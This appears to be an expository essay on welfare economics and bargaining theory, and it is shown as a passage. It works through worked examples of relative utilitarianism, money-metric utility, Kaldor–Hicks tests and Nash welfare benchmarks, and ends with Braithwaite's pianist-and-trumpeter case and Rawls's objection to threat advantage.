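- Removing options leaves the difference in inefficiency between the remaining ones unchanged, as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option are still as good as they were.
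- Copying the whole problem, people included, leaves these differences unchanged.
- Every problem has an option with zero inefficiency.

The third condition means that a coin toss between two equally inefficient options is rated no better for giving both people a chance. The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Gonczarowski and Segev accept the point, since they want to measure the total loss and not how it is divided among people.

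Plan D now has no effect, because both farmers prefer plan A to it. But the no-water option is also dominated, so only A and B remain to set the scale. A scores 1 for Mira and 0 for Tomas, B scores the reverse, and the two plans tie. The measure ignores what the planner knows about how much risk of no water each farmer would accept. It also gives only limited protection against changes in the list of options. In the example from Hall and colleagues, z at (1, 8) is the first person's favourite, so it is undominated, and x again beats y, by an average score of 0.67 to 0.5.

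Gonczarowski and Segev apply the measure to the allocation of objects without money, such as student rooms or school places. A common method, random serial dictatorship, puts people in random order and lets each take their favourite among the objects left. It gives nobody a reason to lie, but it uses only rankings, which can make the allocation inefficient. Suppose four people rank four flats in the same order. Ana cares only about getting the best one. Ben is nearly as happy with the second, and the other two are nearly as happy with any flat except the last. A planner who knew this could satisfy three of them. A random order satisfies Ana with probability 1/4, Ben with 1/2 and the others with 3/4 each, or 2.25 people on average. The inefficiency is the shortfall of 0.75 divided by four people, or about 0.19.

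Random serial dictatorship has a worst-case inefficiency of at most ln 2, about 0.69. Gonczarowski and Segev also show that with n people, any method that uses only rankings has a worst-case inefficiency of at least 1/2 − 1/n. Therefore, no such method can improve on the worst case of random serial dictatorship by more than about 28 per cent. The result requires a measure whose values are comparable across allocation problems, because the worst case is a maximum over all of them. Nash welfare could not be used directly because its scores have arbitrary units.

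### Who draws up the list

Relative utilitarianism can give terrible answers if the list contains only feasible options. Peitler and Schlag retell an example from the economist David Pearce. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. With only x and y on the list, x scores 4 and y scores 1. If we add four infeasible options, in each of which a different healthy child dies, losing one toy barely lowers a healthy child's score because the loss is tiny compared with death. Then y scores almost 5 and x scores 4.

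The longer list gives the right answer because it includes each child's death, which now sets the zero of that child's welfare scale. The planner has reintroduced a benchmark through the list. Dhillon and Mertens need something similar, since they assume a set of options broad enough to include each person's best and worst possible outcomes.

Peitler and Schlag give separate axioms for two versions of the rule, one that scales utilities by the feasible options and one that scales them by all possible options. They recommend using the feasible options for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties could achieve, and all possible options for policy, where decisions come one after another and should be consistent. They also warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each decision can justify almost any choice.

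Whether a list of options is easier to defend than a benchmark depends on where the list comes from. A housing office with forty empty flats didn't pick those flats to favour anyone, and applicants can check the list by visiting them. The flats are therefore a better starting point than a hypothetical state that someone has to describe. A government choosing a budget has no ready-made list. It must decide, for example, whether abolishing the public health service counts as an option. Including abolition widens the utility range of everyone who depends on the service, which reduces the weight of their preferences about schools and roads. Excluding dominated options doesn't remove abolition from the list if some taxpayers would welcome it.

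In such open-ended decisions, the list of options seems harder to defend than a benchmark. The planner has to name the benchmark, which is a single state, so people who dislike it can object. The list sets a separate top and bottom for each person, so one addition can change many weights at once. Few people would notice, because drawing up a list looks like clerical work. Fixing the full list before anyone knows which choices will arise reduces the risk of manipulation, but the planner still has to decide how bad the worst possibility on it should be.

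### When a person's best option is poor

Suppose the cooperative has 100 litres a minute to share. Mira can use all of it, but Tomas's field is small and he can use only 40. Up to those limits, each of them values every litre the same. If the benchmark is that neither gets any water, Nash welfare gives Tomas 40 litres and Mira 60. Relative utilitarianism gives the same split, because a litre is 1/40 of Tomas's range and 1/100 of Mira's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Tomas 28.6 litres and Mira 71.4, so each gets 71 per cent of the most they could use.

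*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives the fairness argument for this rule, that people with better options should come out better off. That may be reasonable between two firms, each of which brings its opportunities to the deal. It is less convincing for Tomas, who gets less water under the rule because his field is small, when the field may be small because his grandparents weren't allowed to buy land.

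Relative utilitarianism may err in the other direction by giving a small range as much weight as a large one. Peitler and Schlag consider a firm that sells to students and adults in equal numbers. With separate prices of $20 and $35, the students get $10,000 more in value than they pay, and the adults get $61,250 more. With a single price of $30, these figures become $2,500 and $80,000, so the total is higher. If the goods were free, the students would gain $40,000 and the adults $245,000. Moving to a single price lowers the students' share of their maximum gain from 25 to 6 per cent and raises the adults' share from 25 to 33 per cent, so relative utilitarianism ranks separate prices higher.

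Scoring each person from 0 to 1 over the available options helps people whose range is small, who are not always badly off. Imagine a housing office that has only one-bedroom flats. A family of six scores 1 when it gets the flat nearest the school, even though that flat is too small for it. An applicant who uses a wheelchair and can live in only one of the flats is also scored from 0 to 1. The rule therefore gives the family's wish for a shorter walk the same weight as the other applicant's need for an accessible home. Gonczarowski and Segev's measure does the same if both differences lie between undominated options.

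The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the zero-one scale is the only way to compare it between people. Since the scale is unfair, he concluded, welfare must be something else. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that his argument for the first claim fails. The reply seems right, because a planner who gives more weight to the wheelchair user can appeal to what the preferences are about, and neither the list of options nor the lottery choices contain that information.

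## Benchmarks stated in money, prices and goods

Economists who evaluate taxes, tolls and public works look at what people buy and translate each person's gain or loss into an amount of money. They seldom ask anyone to choose between lotteries. The translation uses only how a person ranks bundles of goods, apparently without needing a worst imaginable state or a list of options. It does need a reference point, because the amount of money that matches a change depends on the person's situation and the prices they face.

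### One seat and four prices

The compensating variation of a change is the amount a person could give up after it and still be as well off as before. If the change is bad, the amount is negative, and its size is the payment that would make up for the loss. The equivalent variation is the payment that would make the person as well off without the change as the change would make them. The compensating variation uses the old level of welfare and the new prices, while the equivalent variation uses the new level of welfare and the old prices.

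Suppose Alma holds a season seat at a theatre and Boris would like it. Alma would need at least 100 to give it up, and Boris would pay at most 60. If Boris held it, he would need at least 90, and Alma would pay at most 70. Both are being rational, because what people will pay is limited by their budgets, and holding the seat makes a person richer. Karney and Malik (2024), in *The WTP-WTA Gap for Public Goods*, trace part of the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept for public goods to the preferences themselves.

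If each person's other money is the same whoever has the seat, these four numbers give both variations. Losing the seat is as bad for Alma as keeping it and paying 70, and getting it is as good for Boris as receiving 90 in cash.

| Move | Sum of compensating variations | Sum of equivalent variations |
|---|---|---|
| Seat goes from Alma to Boris | 60 − 100 = −40 | 90 − 70 = +20 |
| Seat goes from Boris to Alma | 70 − 90 = −20 | 100 − 60 = +40 |

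A theatre that adds up compensating variations leaves the seat with whoever has it, whereas one that uses equivalent variations always favours moving it. As Eden (2020) notes in *Aggregating Welfare Gains*, the two measures are the same except that the initial and final states are swapped, so each total reappears in the other row with its sign reversed.

Compensating variation can misrank two options even for a single person. Capéau, Decoster and De Sadeleer (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons by means of money metric utilities*, credit this point to earlier work by Pauwels. For example, a person has an income of 100 and always spends half of it on each of two goods, both priced at 1. One reform raises the first price to 4 and the income to 140. The other leaves prices alone and cuts the income to 60. Money buys half as much at the new prices, so the person would need 200 to restore the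 old standard of living. The compensating variation is therefore a loss of 60 for the first reform and 40 for the second, which ranks the second higher. But the person prefers the first reform, because 140 at the new prices is worth 70 at the old ones. The equivalent variation measures both losses at the old prices, as 30 and 40, and so ranks the reforms correctly.

### Gainers who could compensate losers

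In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test that would let economists recommend reforms without comparing one person's welfare with another's. A change passes Kaldor's test if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not have paid the gainers enough to give it up. Cost–benefit analysts use something close to Kaldor's test when they add up what the gainers would pay for a change and subtract what the losers would need in compensation.

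Neither Alma nor Boris could pay enough to compensate the other for losing the seat, so Kaldor's test favors leaving it with whoever has it. Hicks's test approves moving it in either direction. If Alma has the seat, she would pay at most 70 to keep it and Boris would want 90 to drop his claim, so the move to Boris passes. The move back also passes, because Boris couldn't pay Alma enough to drop hers.

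Kaldor's test can also approve a move in both directions when the two states contain different goods. Suppose Mira likes a loaf of bread twice as much as a bottle of wine, and Tomas likes a bottle twice as much as a loaf. In the first state, Tomas has four loaves and a bottle and Mira has nothing. In the second, Mira has one loaf and four bottles and Tomas has nothing. After a move to the second state, Mira could give Tomas three bottles, which are worth as much to him as everything he had, and keep a loaf and a bottle. After a move back, Tomas could give Mira three loaves, which are worth as much to her as everything she had, and also keep a loaf and a bottle. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) retells a textbook version of this reversal. Tibor Scitovsky, who pointed out the problem in 1941, suggested requiring a change to pass both tests, but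 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the combined test can still rank three or more states in a circle. For that reason, *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) recommends average compensating variation for judging one alternative against the status quo and not for finding the best policy, though the seat example shows that this narrower use is not neutral either.

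Another question is why potential compensation should count. If the gainers compensate the losers, everyone is better off and the change needs no special test, but if they don't, the losers are left worse off. Rich people can usually pay more for what they want, so changes that favour them pass the test more easily, and they keep the money. *Kaldor Hicks Fallacy* (2023) describes the usual defence, which is that the test measures only efficiency and that redistribution is an important but separate decision.

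The line between efficiency and distribution depends on the unit the planner counts in. Suppose Tomas owns a crate of apples that is worth $5 to him and $10 to Mira, and she buys it for $8. If the planner counts in dollars, moving the crate adds $5 to the total and the payment adds nothing, so the move looks like a gain in efficiency and the payment looks like redistribution. If the planner counts in crates, the $8 is worth 0.8 crates to Mira and 1.6 to Tomas, so the payment adds 0.8 crates to the total and moving the crate adds nothing.

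### The least spending that would do

Most of these troubles come from reference prices that shift with the comparison. Money-metric utility fixes them. It is the least a person would have to spend, at given reference prices, to be as well off as they are now:

M(x; p) = the lowest cost p·y of any bundle y that the person finds at least as good as x.

Equivalent variation is the change in this number at the prices before a reform, and compensating variation is the change at the prices after it, as Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018) explain in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*

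With fixed prices, M ranks each person's bundles as that person does, but comparisons of M between people depend heavily on which prices are used. Suppose Vera and Oskar each hold one loaf and one cheese. Both have Cobb–Douglas preferences, so each values a bundle by raising the quantities to exponents and multiplying the results. Vera's exponents are 3/4 on bread and 1/4 on cheese, and Oskar's are 1/4 and 3/4. If bread costs p₁ and cheese costs p₂, the least cost of a bundle that Vera finds as good as (1, 1) is 1.755 × p₁^(3/4) × p₂^(1/4). For Oskar, the formula is the same with the exponents swapped.

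| Reference prices (bread, cheese) | Vera | Oskar |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| (4, 1) | 4.96 | 2.48 |
| (1, 4) | 2.48 | 4.96 |

So Vera and Oskar are equally well off, or either one is twice as well off as the other, depending on the reference prices. When bread is expensive, Oskar could give up most of his loaf for cheese and get by on half the money, but Vera could not. Their lives are the same in every row. The choice of reference prices can also favour a whole class of people, since high reference prices for luxuries raise the measured welfare of those who consume them. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Money metric utilitarianism*, credit the economist David Donaldson with this warning.

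One way to avoid choosing reference prices is to use each person's own prices. Studies of work and leisure often price an hour of leisure at the person's own wage. Suppose two people have the same Cobb-Douglas preferences, with exponents of 1/2, and the same bundle, (1, 1), but one faces prices of (1, 1) and the other (4, 1). Their money metrics are 2 and 4, although neither would mind swapping places. Capéau and colleagues count this as a violation of the principle that people with the same preferences should be ranked as those preferences rank their bundles. They found such violations to be common among single Belgian adults.

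Using today's market prices for everyone has the same bias as the theatre example, though it looks more neutral. Suppose Vera and Oskar share two loaves and two cheeses. If each starts with one of each and they trade, the prices of a loaf and a cheese are (1, 1). Vera gets 1.5 loaves and half a cheese, and Oskar gets half a loaf and 1.5 cheeses. If Vera instead owned everything, she would be content to keep it at prices of (3, 1).

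| | Sum of money metrics at (1, 1) | Sum of money metrics at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, then trade | 4.00 | 7.19 |
| Vera owns everything | 3.51 | 8.00 |

Each state ranks best when measured at its own prices, including the state in which Oskar starves. Chambers and Hayashi show that, in general, the sum of equivalent variations at current prices never favours leaving an efficient allocation. Nobody needs to spend more than a bundle's market value to be as well off as with that bundle, so the amounts people need can never add up to more than the market value of all the goods, and a market equilibrium reaches that limit. Schlee and Khan (2022), in *Money Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, prove the result for a wide class of consumers, including some whose choices fit no preference ranking. Equivalent variation could favour every move in the case of Alma and Boris because they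 had no market for seats.

Chambers and Hayashi conclude that the prices have to come from outside the situation under study, and they allow a planner to average over several price lists. Germain (2025), in *Consumer welfare beyond GDP*, tries to derive the prices from fairness. Two of the axioms are that the market outcome should stand when everyone has the same budget and prices, and that swapping the bundles of two people with the same tastes should make no difference. Together with a limited requirement that unaffected people shouldn't influence the ranking, these axioms lead to reference prices that reflect the economy's average purchasing power. This is more principled than leaving the prices to a researcher's discretion, but the planner still chooses which economy to average over, and an average over Belgium will differ from one over the world.

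Another approach uses proportional gains. Robert Lucas measured the gain from a policy as the percentage rise in all of a person's present consumption that would be equally good for them. Eden asks which social rules can use these percentages as their only information about preferences. If each person would divide their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor, only one such rule respects unanimity and a weak form of anonymity. It expresses each gain as a factor, so that a 10 per cent gain is 1.10, and approves a change if the product of the factors is greater than 1. A change that gives one person 10 per cent more and another 8 per cent less scores 1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012 and passes. Reversing the change scores 1/1.012 and fails, so the rule does not favour a state for being the current one. Under Eden's assumption, the rule has the same form as Nash welfare with zero consumption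 as everyone's benchmark, and it fails for the same reason when someone consumes nothing.

### When adding up rejects a gift to the poor

Paul Samuelson coined the term "money metric" and called adding up the numbers across people a "perversion". Caradonna and Raines give an example in which the sum ranks two tax reforms differently depending on the reference prices. Three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent on the first of two goods. Reform A taxes the first good and reform B taxes the second, and both raise the same revenue. At reference prices of (2, 1), B looks better, with a summed loss of 1.31 against 1.55 under A. At (1, 2), A looks better, with a loss of 1.21 against 1.44 under B, and at the actual prices of (1, 1) the two reforms tie. Counting each household's loss as a share of its consumption gives 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so A looks better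 on that measure.

The best-known objection to summing money metrics, from Blackorby and Donaldson (1988) in *Money metric utility*, is that the sum can fall when a richer person gives to a poorer one. Suppose everyone cares only about bread up to ten loaves, and each loaf after that is worth something only with a bottle of wine. Both goods cost 1. A rich person has 20 loaves and 10 bottles, so a money metric of 30, and a poor person has 5 loaves, so a money metric of 5. If the rich person gives the poor person two loaves, two of the bottles become useless. The rich person is then as well off as with 18 loaves and 8 bottles, which cost 26. The poor person's money metric rises to 7, so the total falls from 35 to 33.

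When money passes from a richer person to a poorer one, the richer person's money metric can fall by more than the poorer person's rises. Some preferences make this leak as large as one likes, so the only welfare functions based on money metrics that approve every such transfer are those, such as maximin, that give the poorer person absolute priority. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that welfare analysis based on money metrics was flawed. Fleurbaey and Maniquet concluded from the same fact that the planner should use money metrics and look only at the worst off. According to *The nonconcavity of money-metric utility* (Khan and Schlee, 2017) and *Money-metrics in local welfare analysis* (2023), the leak is impossible only if people at every level of wealth would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Poor households do not spend extra money as rich ones do, so that exception is little help.

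Bosmans and colleagues reject the premise that a planner must approve every transfer from richer to poorer. In the example, the rich person is left with two bottles that are no use to anyone, and the total falls by their price. The transfer improves equity but reduces efficiency, and people may differ on whether it is worthwhile. They therefore require approval only for transfers that change neither the total goods nor the set of total bundles that could keep everyone as well off as they are. Such a transfer never changes the sum of money metrics. Combined with anonymity, continuity, the rule that more of everything for someone is an improvement, and the rule that only distances along a common scale of reference sets count, this requirement leaves exactly one family of measures. Each measure takes money metrics at some fixed prices and combines them with a continuous function that rises with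 each person's number and never falls when a transfer narrows the gap between two people's numbers without changing their sum.

The family includes both the plain sum, which rejects the gift of bread, and the product, which approves it (26 × 7 = 182, against 30 × 5 = 150). The theorem rebuts the objection that money metrics are unfit for welfare analysis, but it doesn't determine which function to use. A planner who thinks that a hungry person's two loaves matter more than two idle bottles has to choose a function that reflects this. The theorem doesn't determine the prices either. Bosmans and colleagues suggest relying only on rankings that hold for a whole range of prices, and a range from (1, 4) to (4, 1) would leave Vera and Oskar unranked.

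### The same bundle for everyone

A planner can also use a bundle of goods as the reference, without prices. Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*, call an allocation egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as their own, so that each person is as well off as in an imaginary economy where everyone holds that bundle. Equal division, the earlier benchmark for Nash welfare, has this property but is usually inefficient, so the aim is to find an efficient allocation that also has it.

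In practice the planner fixes a reference bundle r and describes each person by the multiple of r that is as good as what they have. For Vera and Oskar, with two loaves and two cheeses to share and r = (1, 1), the efficient allocation with equal multiples is the one they reached by trading. Each is as well off as with 1.14 loaves and 1.14 cheeses, which the economy could not actually give to both. With r = (4, 1), the answer changes:

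| Reference bundle | Vera gets (loaves, cheeses) | Oskar gets |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 1.50) |
| (4, 1) | (1.76, 0.91) | (0.24, 1.09) |

If the reference bundle r is heavy in bread, it suits Vera well, so she needs a lot before she counts as level with Oskar, and he ends up worse off than under an equal split. The planner can prevent this by making r proportional to the total stock. An equal split then gives everyone the same multiple of r, and an efficient allocation can only raise that multiple. But r now changes with the stock, so a larger stock is no longer guaranteed to benefit everyone. A fixed r does guarantee this, because more goods raise the common multiple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this solidarity as the main advantage of egalitarian equivalence over the rival ideal in which nobody prefers anyone else's bundle.

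The theorem about money metrics also applies to these multiples. No continuous welfare function that rises with each person's multiple approves every transfer that preserves efficiency. Planners who favour egalitarian equivalence tend to look only at the lowest multiple. The theorem doesn't cover this approach, because the lowest multiple doesn't rise when only a better-off person gains.

### What the numbers compare

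Chambers and Hayashi insist that money metrics have no meaning as interpersonal comparisons. They treat the numbers only as a way to write down a social ranking that follows from axioms about aggregate data, so they think a critic should attack the axioms. Bosmans and colleagues say that two people with the same number count as equally well off, and that the choice of reference sets is a value judgement about how to compare them. Their description is more candid, at least once a planner uses the numbers to decide who is poor. "Vera is twice as well off as Oskar" then means that, at prices of (4, 1), the cheapest bundle she likes as much as her own costs twice as much as the cheapest bundle he likes as much as his.

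It does not measure how either of them feels. If Oskar is depressed and Vera cheerful, but their rankings of bundles stay the same, every number above stays the same too. Eden explains that some theorists welcome this because, on a view associated with John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, people are responsible for how much satisfaction they draw from their resources, and society should attend only to the resources.

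Treating people with equal budgets as equally well off is easier to accept when they differ in expensive tastes than when one of them has a disability. If two people each have 1,000 a month and face the same prices, both have a money metric of 1,000 at those prices, even if one has to spend 300 on adapted transport to get to work. The measure counts them as equally well off because it treats the need for transport as a preference. To correct the figure, the planner would have to decide which differences in spending reflect needs and which reflect tastes, and the purchases look the same in either case.

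## How inequity in the benchmark survives in the outcome

If a planner measures gains from a benchmark, the 300 a month that a person spends on adapted transport cancels out, because the person pays it whether or not the planner's scheme goes ahead. The planner therefore doesn't have to decide whether the transport is a need or a taste. But the person is still 300 a month short afterwards, and the shortfall didn't affect the decision.

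A shortfall that others don't share can be an external inequity, one that arises outside the decision at hand and is already present in the benchmark. In the highway example from Elokda and colleagues, some marginalised drivers have longer trips because they live farther out, which the priority lanes did not cause. Elokda and colleagues warn that this inequity will persist in the allocation that maximises Nash welfare unless the planner explicitly accounts for it. They regard whether the planner should do so as an open policy question.

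### Two drivers and one priority place

Suppose Nell's trip to work takes 20 minutes and Farah's takes 60. There is one priority place each morning, it saves whoever gets it 10 minutes, and the two are always equally pressed for time. The benchmark is the road without priority lanes. If Nell gets the place with probability q, she gains 10q minutes on average and Farah gains 10(1 − q). The score is

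10q × 10(1 − q) = 100q(1 − q),

which is largest at q = 1/2. Each driver gets the place half the time, and their average trips fall to 15 and 55 minutes. Farah spent 40 minutes longer on the road than Nell before the lanes opened, and she still does.

A planner who was willing to compare their minutes could give Farah the place every morning. The trips would then take 20 and 50 minutes, the same 70-minute total as with the coin toss, so narrowing the gap would lengthen Nell's trip but would not waste any road space.

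The length of Farah's trip plays no part in the calculation. To see why, write each person's utility as

uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) − eᵢ,

where vᵢ(x) is what option x does for person i and eᵢ is a burden that person i bears under every option, including the benchmark x₀. The gain is

uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x₀) = (vᵢ(x) − eᵢ) − (vᵢ(x₀) − eᵢ) = vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(x₀).

The burden has dropped out of the calculation, so the planner would still toss a coin if Farah's trip took five hours. The same thing happens in the model that Elokda and colleagues use. A driver's reward without a priority place is part of the total under every allocation, so it disappears when the planner subtracts the benchmark.

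The cancellation assumes that the burden doesn't change how much the options matter to the person, but in real life it often does. Suppose the long drive leaves Farah so tired that a saved minute is worth three times as much to her as it would be after a short drive. Her gain becomes 30(1 − q), and every score triples. The best choice is still a coin toss, because tripling a person's gains is mathematically the same as changing that person's unit.

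The burden starts to matter if the planner can divide the saving more finely. Suppose the planner can split the 10 minutes between the drivers in any way by retiming the traffic lights, and each driver's discomfort is the square of their trip time. A minute saved now reduces Farah's discomfort by about three times as much as Nell's. Nash welfare gives Farah 5.2 minutes and Nell 4.8, so the gap between their trips shrinks from 40 minutes to about 39.5. A planner who took the discomfort numbers as comparable and minimised their total would give Farah all 10 minutes.

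The benchmark is only partly responsible for this. Utilitarianism also disregards a burden that is the same under every option, since subtracting eᵢ from person i's utility lowers every total by the same amount. So does any rule that uses only gains. A planner needs level comparisons, as in maximin, to respond to such a burden directly. But a utilitarian still responds to Farah's exhaustion indirectly, because it makes her minutes more valuable. Under Nash welfare, most of that response disappears too.

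Elokda and colleagues prove that two users who differ only in the scale of their urgency gain in proportion to that scale, which they present as equal treatment of equals. Nell and Farah are equals in that sense once the longer trip has dropped out of the calculation. Someone who thinks Farah has a stronger claim will object that she and Nell were never equals. The theorem can't settle that objection because it rests on an assumption about which differences between people should matter.

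### When a weak fallback lowers someone's share

In the highway case Farah gets the same access to the lanes as Nell. She can do worse than that if the scheme lifts part of her burden. Suppose 20 of her 60 minutes come from a queue at a merge, which will vanish when the new lanes open, whoever gets the priority place. Her gain is then 20 + 10(1 − q) and Nell's is still 10q. The product is

10q × (30 − 10q),

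which rises all the way to q = 1. Nell now gets the place every morning. The average trips are 10 minutes for Nell and 40 for Farah, when a coin toss would have given them 15 and 35.

The algebra differs from the earlier case by one term. If a burden hᵢ falls on person i only at the benchmark, it lowers uᵢ(x₀) but not uᵢ(x), so the gain is vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(x₀) + hᵢ. A larger hᵢ means a larger gain under every option, and so a smaller implicit weight. Farah has so much to gain from the new road that another ten minutes would increase her gain by only a small proportion.

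Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* illustrates this problem with workers in a labour market with high unemployment, who may accept subhuman wages because they would starve without a contract. Sen argued that their agreement doesn't make the outcome desirable. Even if a settlement treats both sides symmetrically in dividing the gains from the bargain, we can still say that the employer exploited the workers' weak position.

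Suppose a worker produces 100 a day for a firm that earns nothing without the worker. The firm's utility is linear in money. The worker's is the logarithm of daily income, so each extra coin matters less to the worker as income rises. Maximising Nash welfare then means choosing the wage w that maximises (100 − w) × log(w/c), where c is the worker's daily income without the job.

| Worker's income without the job | Wage under Nash welfare | Wage if the worker's utility were linear |
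|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73 | 75 |
| 10 | 41 | 55 |
| 1 | 24 | 50.50 |

The worker does the same work in every row. With a fallback of 1, a wage of 24 multiplies the worker's income by 24, which is an excellent result by the standard of proportional gains. The last column shows that the weak fallback causes only part of the harm to the worker. The rest comes from the logarithm, which reflects how badly a poor person needs the first part of any wage.

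*Mind the Economy/Justice 127*, a column in Il Sole 24 Ore, finds the same pattern among delivery riders, who accept badly paid jobs because they would otherwise earn nothing. The column calls this the blackmail of vulnerability, even though the arrangement looks mutually beneficial because the platform gets its deliveries and the rider gets some pay. The philosopher Brian Barry, whose argument the column follows, denied that an agreement is in itself a sign of justice.

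Gauthier's proviso doesn't help here, because it removes what people gain by making others worse off. An employer who hires a starving worker may have had no part in the starvation, and the offer makes the worker better off. A planner who objects to a wage of 24 therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the employer having done anything wrong.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, applied the argument to the household. A wife who would be destitute if the marriage broke down has less power to insist on a fair share of the family's food, money and leisure. Sen added that she may also do worse because she values her own well-being too little, as people who have lived with little often do.

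Nash welfare is safe against one form of this. If the wife counts every benefit to herself at half its value, she has only changed her unit, and the split stays the same. But suppose she and her husband are dividing 100, both would have nothing otherwise, and she counts each dollar that goes to him as worth 20 cents to herself while he cares only about his own share. If she receives w, the product is

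(100 − w) × (w + 0.2 × (100 − w)),

and it is largest at w = 37.5. Without that concern for him she would get 50. She may endorse the result, so a planner who wants to overrule it has to claim that her upbringing has distorted her preferences, and this is much harder to establish than a low income.

### Preserved or enlarged

The coin toss leaves Farah's disadvantage unchanged, while the starving worker's disadvantage creates a new one. A planner can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the person would receive more from the decision without the burden. If Farah moved next door to Nell, she would still get the priority place half the time, so the decision preserves the inequity without adding to it. If the worker had 10 a day to fall back on instead of 1, the wage would be 41 instead of 24, so poverty lowers the wage by 17 a day, in addition to whatever harm it already did.

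This test compares a person's result under one benchmark with the same person's result under another, so a planner can apply it without comparing welfare between people. It shows whether a burden leaves its bearer worse off under the planner's decision, but not whether the burden was inequitable.

When utility is linear in money, maximizing Nash welfare gives everyone the same number of dollars above the benchmark, so the gap between two people at the settlement equals their gap at the benchmark. For example, a benchmark of 40 and 0 leads to a split of 70 and 30. The size of the gap doesn't show whether it existed before the settlement. If the first person already has an income of 40, the settlement preserves an existing difference. But a benchmark can also be hypothetical, and then the settlement can create a difference. Mira and Tomas were earning the same amount when she threatened to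 block the stream. The blockade never happened, but the settlement gave her the lead of 15 that it would have produced.

When utility is curved, the gap between rich and poor can widen. In Owen's example, the rich person gets about $54.50 of the $100, which increases their lead over the poor person by about $9.

Even for Nell and Farah, whether the inequity is unchanged depends on how it is measured. The difference between their trips stays at 40 minutes, but Farah's trip goes from 3 times as long as Nell's to almost 3.7 times as long after the lanes open. Differences seem the better measure for commuting, because a person has a fixed number of minutes in the day. For incomes, ratios often seem better, and by that measure adding the same sum to everyone's income reduces inequality.

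### The pianist and the trumpeter

A famous example shows how a settlement can create an inequity between two people who began as equals. In 1954 the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave an inaugural lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, about two bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Each can hear the other, both have only the same hour free each evening, and they want a fair way to share the playing time. Braithwaite gave them these utilities:

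| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |

The important difference is in the last two rows, where Luke prefers silence to both instruments at once and Matthew has the opposite preference.

Braithwaite's solution compares the two men's utilities, so he needed a common unit. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Braithwaite*, explains how he chose it. Each man has a prudent strategy, which gives him the highest payoff he can guarantee himself, and a hostile strategy, which keeps the other man's best possible payoff as low as it can. Braithwaite assumed that each man gains the same amount by switching from prudent to hostile while the other stays prudent. With the numbers above, the switch is worth 2.21 to Luke and 2.76 to Matthew, so one of Matthew's units counts as 0.8 of one of Luke's.

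The next step is a contest over relative advantage, which is Luke's utility minus 0.8 times Matthew's. Luke tries to raise this number and Matthew tries to lower it. Both do best by playing, whatever the other does, so the contest ends in cacophony, with a relative advantage of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for Luke. The men then look for an arrangement that wastes nothing and leaves the relative advantage at −0.6. If Luke has a fraction t of the evenings to himself, his utility is 4 + 3t and Matthew's is 10 − 7t, and

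(4 + 3t) − 0.8 × (10 − 7t) = −0.6

gives t = 17/43. Matthew plays on 26 evenings and Luke on 17.

Luke does worse under Nash welfare. With cacophony as the benchmark, the product is (3 + 3t)(8 − 7t), which is largest at t = 1/14, so Luke gets one evening in 14 and Matthew gets the other 13. With silence as the benchmark, Luke gets 13 evenings in 42. Cacophony is a much worse benchmark for Luke because he is the one who can't stand it.

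Rawls criticized Braithwaite's solution in a footnote to the 1958 article *Justice as Fairness*. Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the din less than Luke does, and if their feelings were reversed, Luke would get the extra evenings. Rawls then supposed that Matthew was a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, and Luke a violinist who played sonatas. Luke would then have nothing to threaten Matthew with, and on Braithwaite's analysis it would be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

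In the footnote, Rawls traces the mistake to starting from the particular case, with the parties' preferences and relative positions taken as given. He proposes instead that people first agree on principles for judging complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them in future circumstances they can't foresee. Matthew would then hesitate to propose that the more tolerant neighbour gets more evenings, because next year he may live beside a drummer who tolerates noise better than he does. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes later passages in which Rawls also counts political power, wealth and native endowments as threat advantages, and measures mutual advantage from equal division instead of from people's present holdings.

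Barry (1979) argued that Braithwaite and the people who proposed rival solutions should have divided opportunity rather than utility. The criticism applies equally to Nash welfare. If the neighbours divide opportunities to play, for instance by taking alternate evenings, nobody needs to ask how much either of them suffers from noise, and Matthew gains no advantage from tolerating it better.

Alternate evenings are not obviously right, though. Matthew's utility rises by 7 when he plays instead of Luke, and Luke's rises by 3 in the reverse case. If those numbers were comparable, Matthew's greater enjoyment would be a decent argument for giving him more evenings. Rawls objects to a different reason for giving him more, which is that he can make Luke miserable while losing little himself. Braithwaite's 26 evenings reflect both reasons, and a planner cannot separate them without a trustworthy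 common unit of utility.

### Whether a bargaining solution claims to be fair

Defenders of bargaining theory can reply that they never claimed its outcomes were just. In his 1950 paper, Nash asks what two rational bargainers would expect to get. On that reading, a wage of 24 is a prediction of what a starving worker would get, not a recommendation. Rawls accepts this, and explicitly exempts game theory from his criticism as an account of how rational and amoral egoists might behave.

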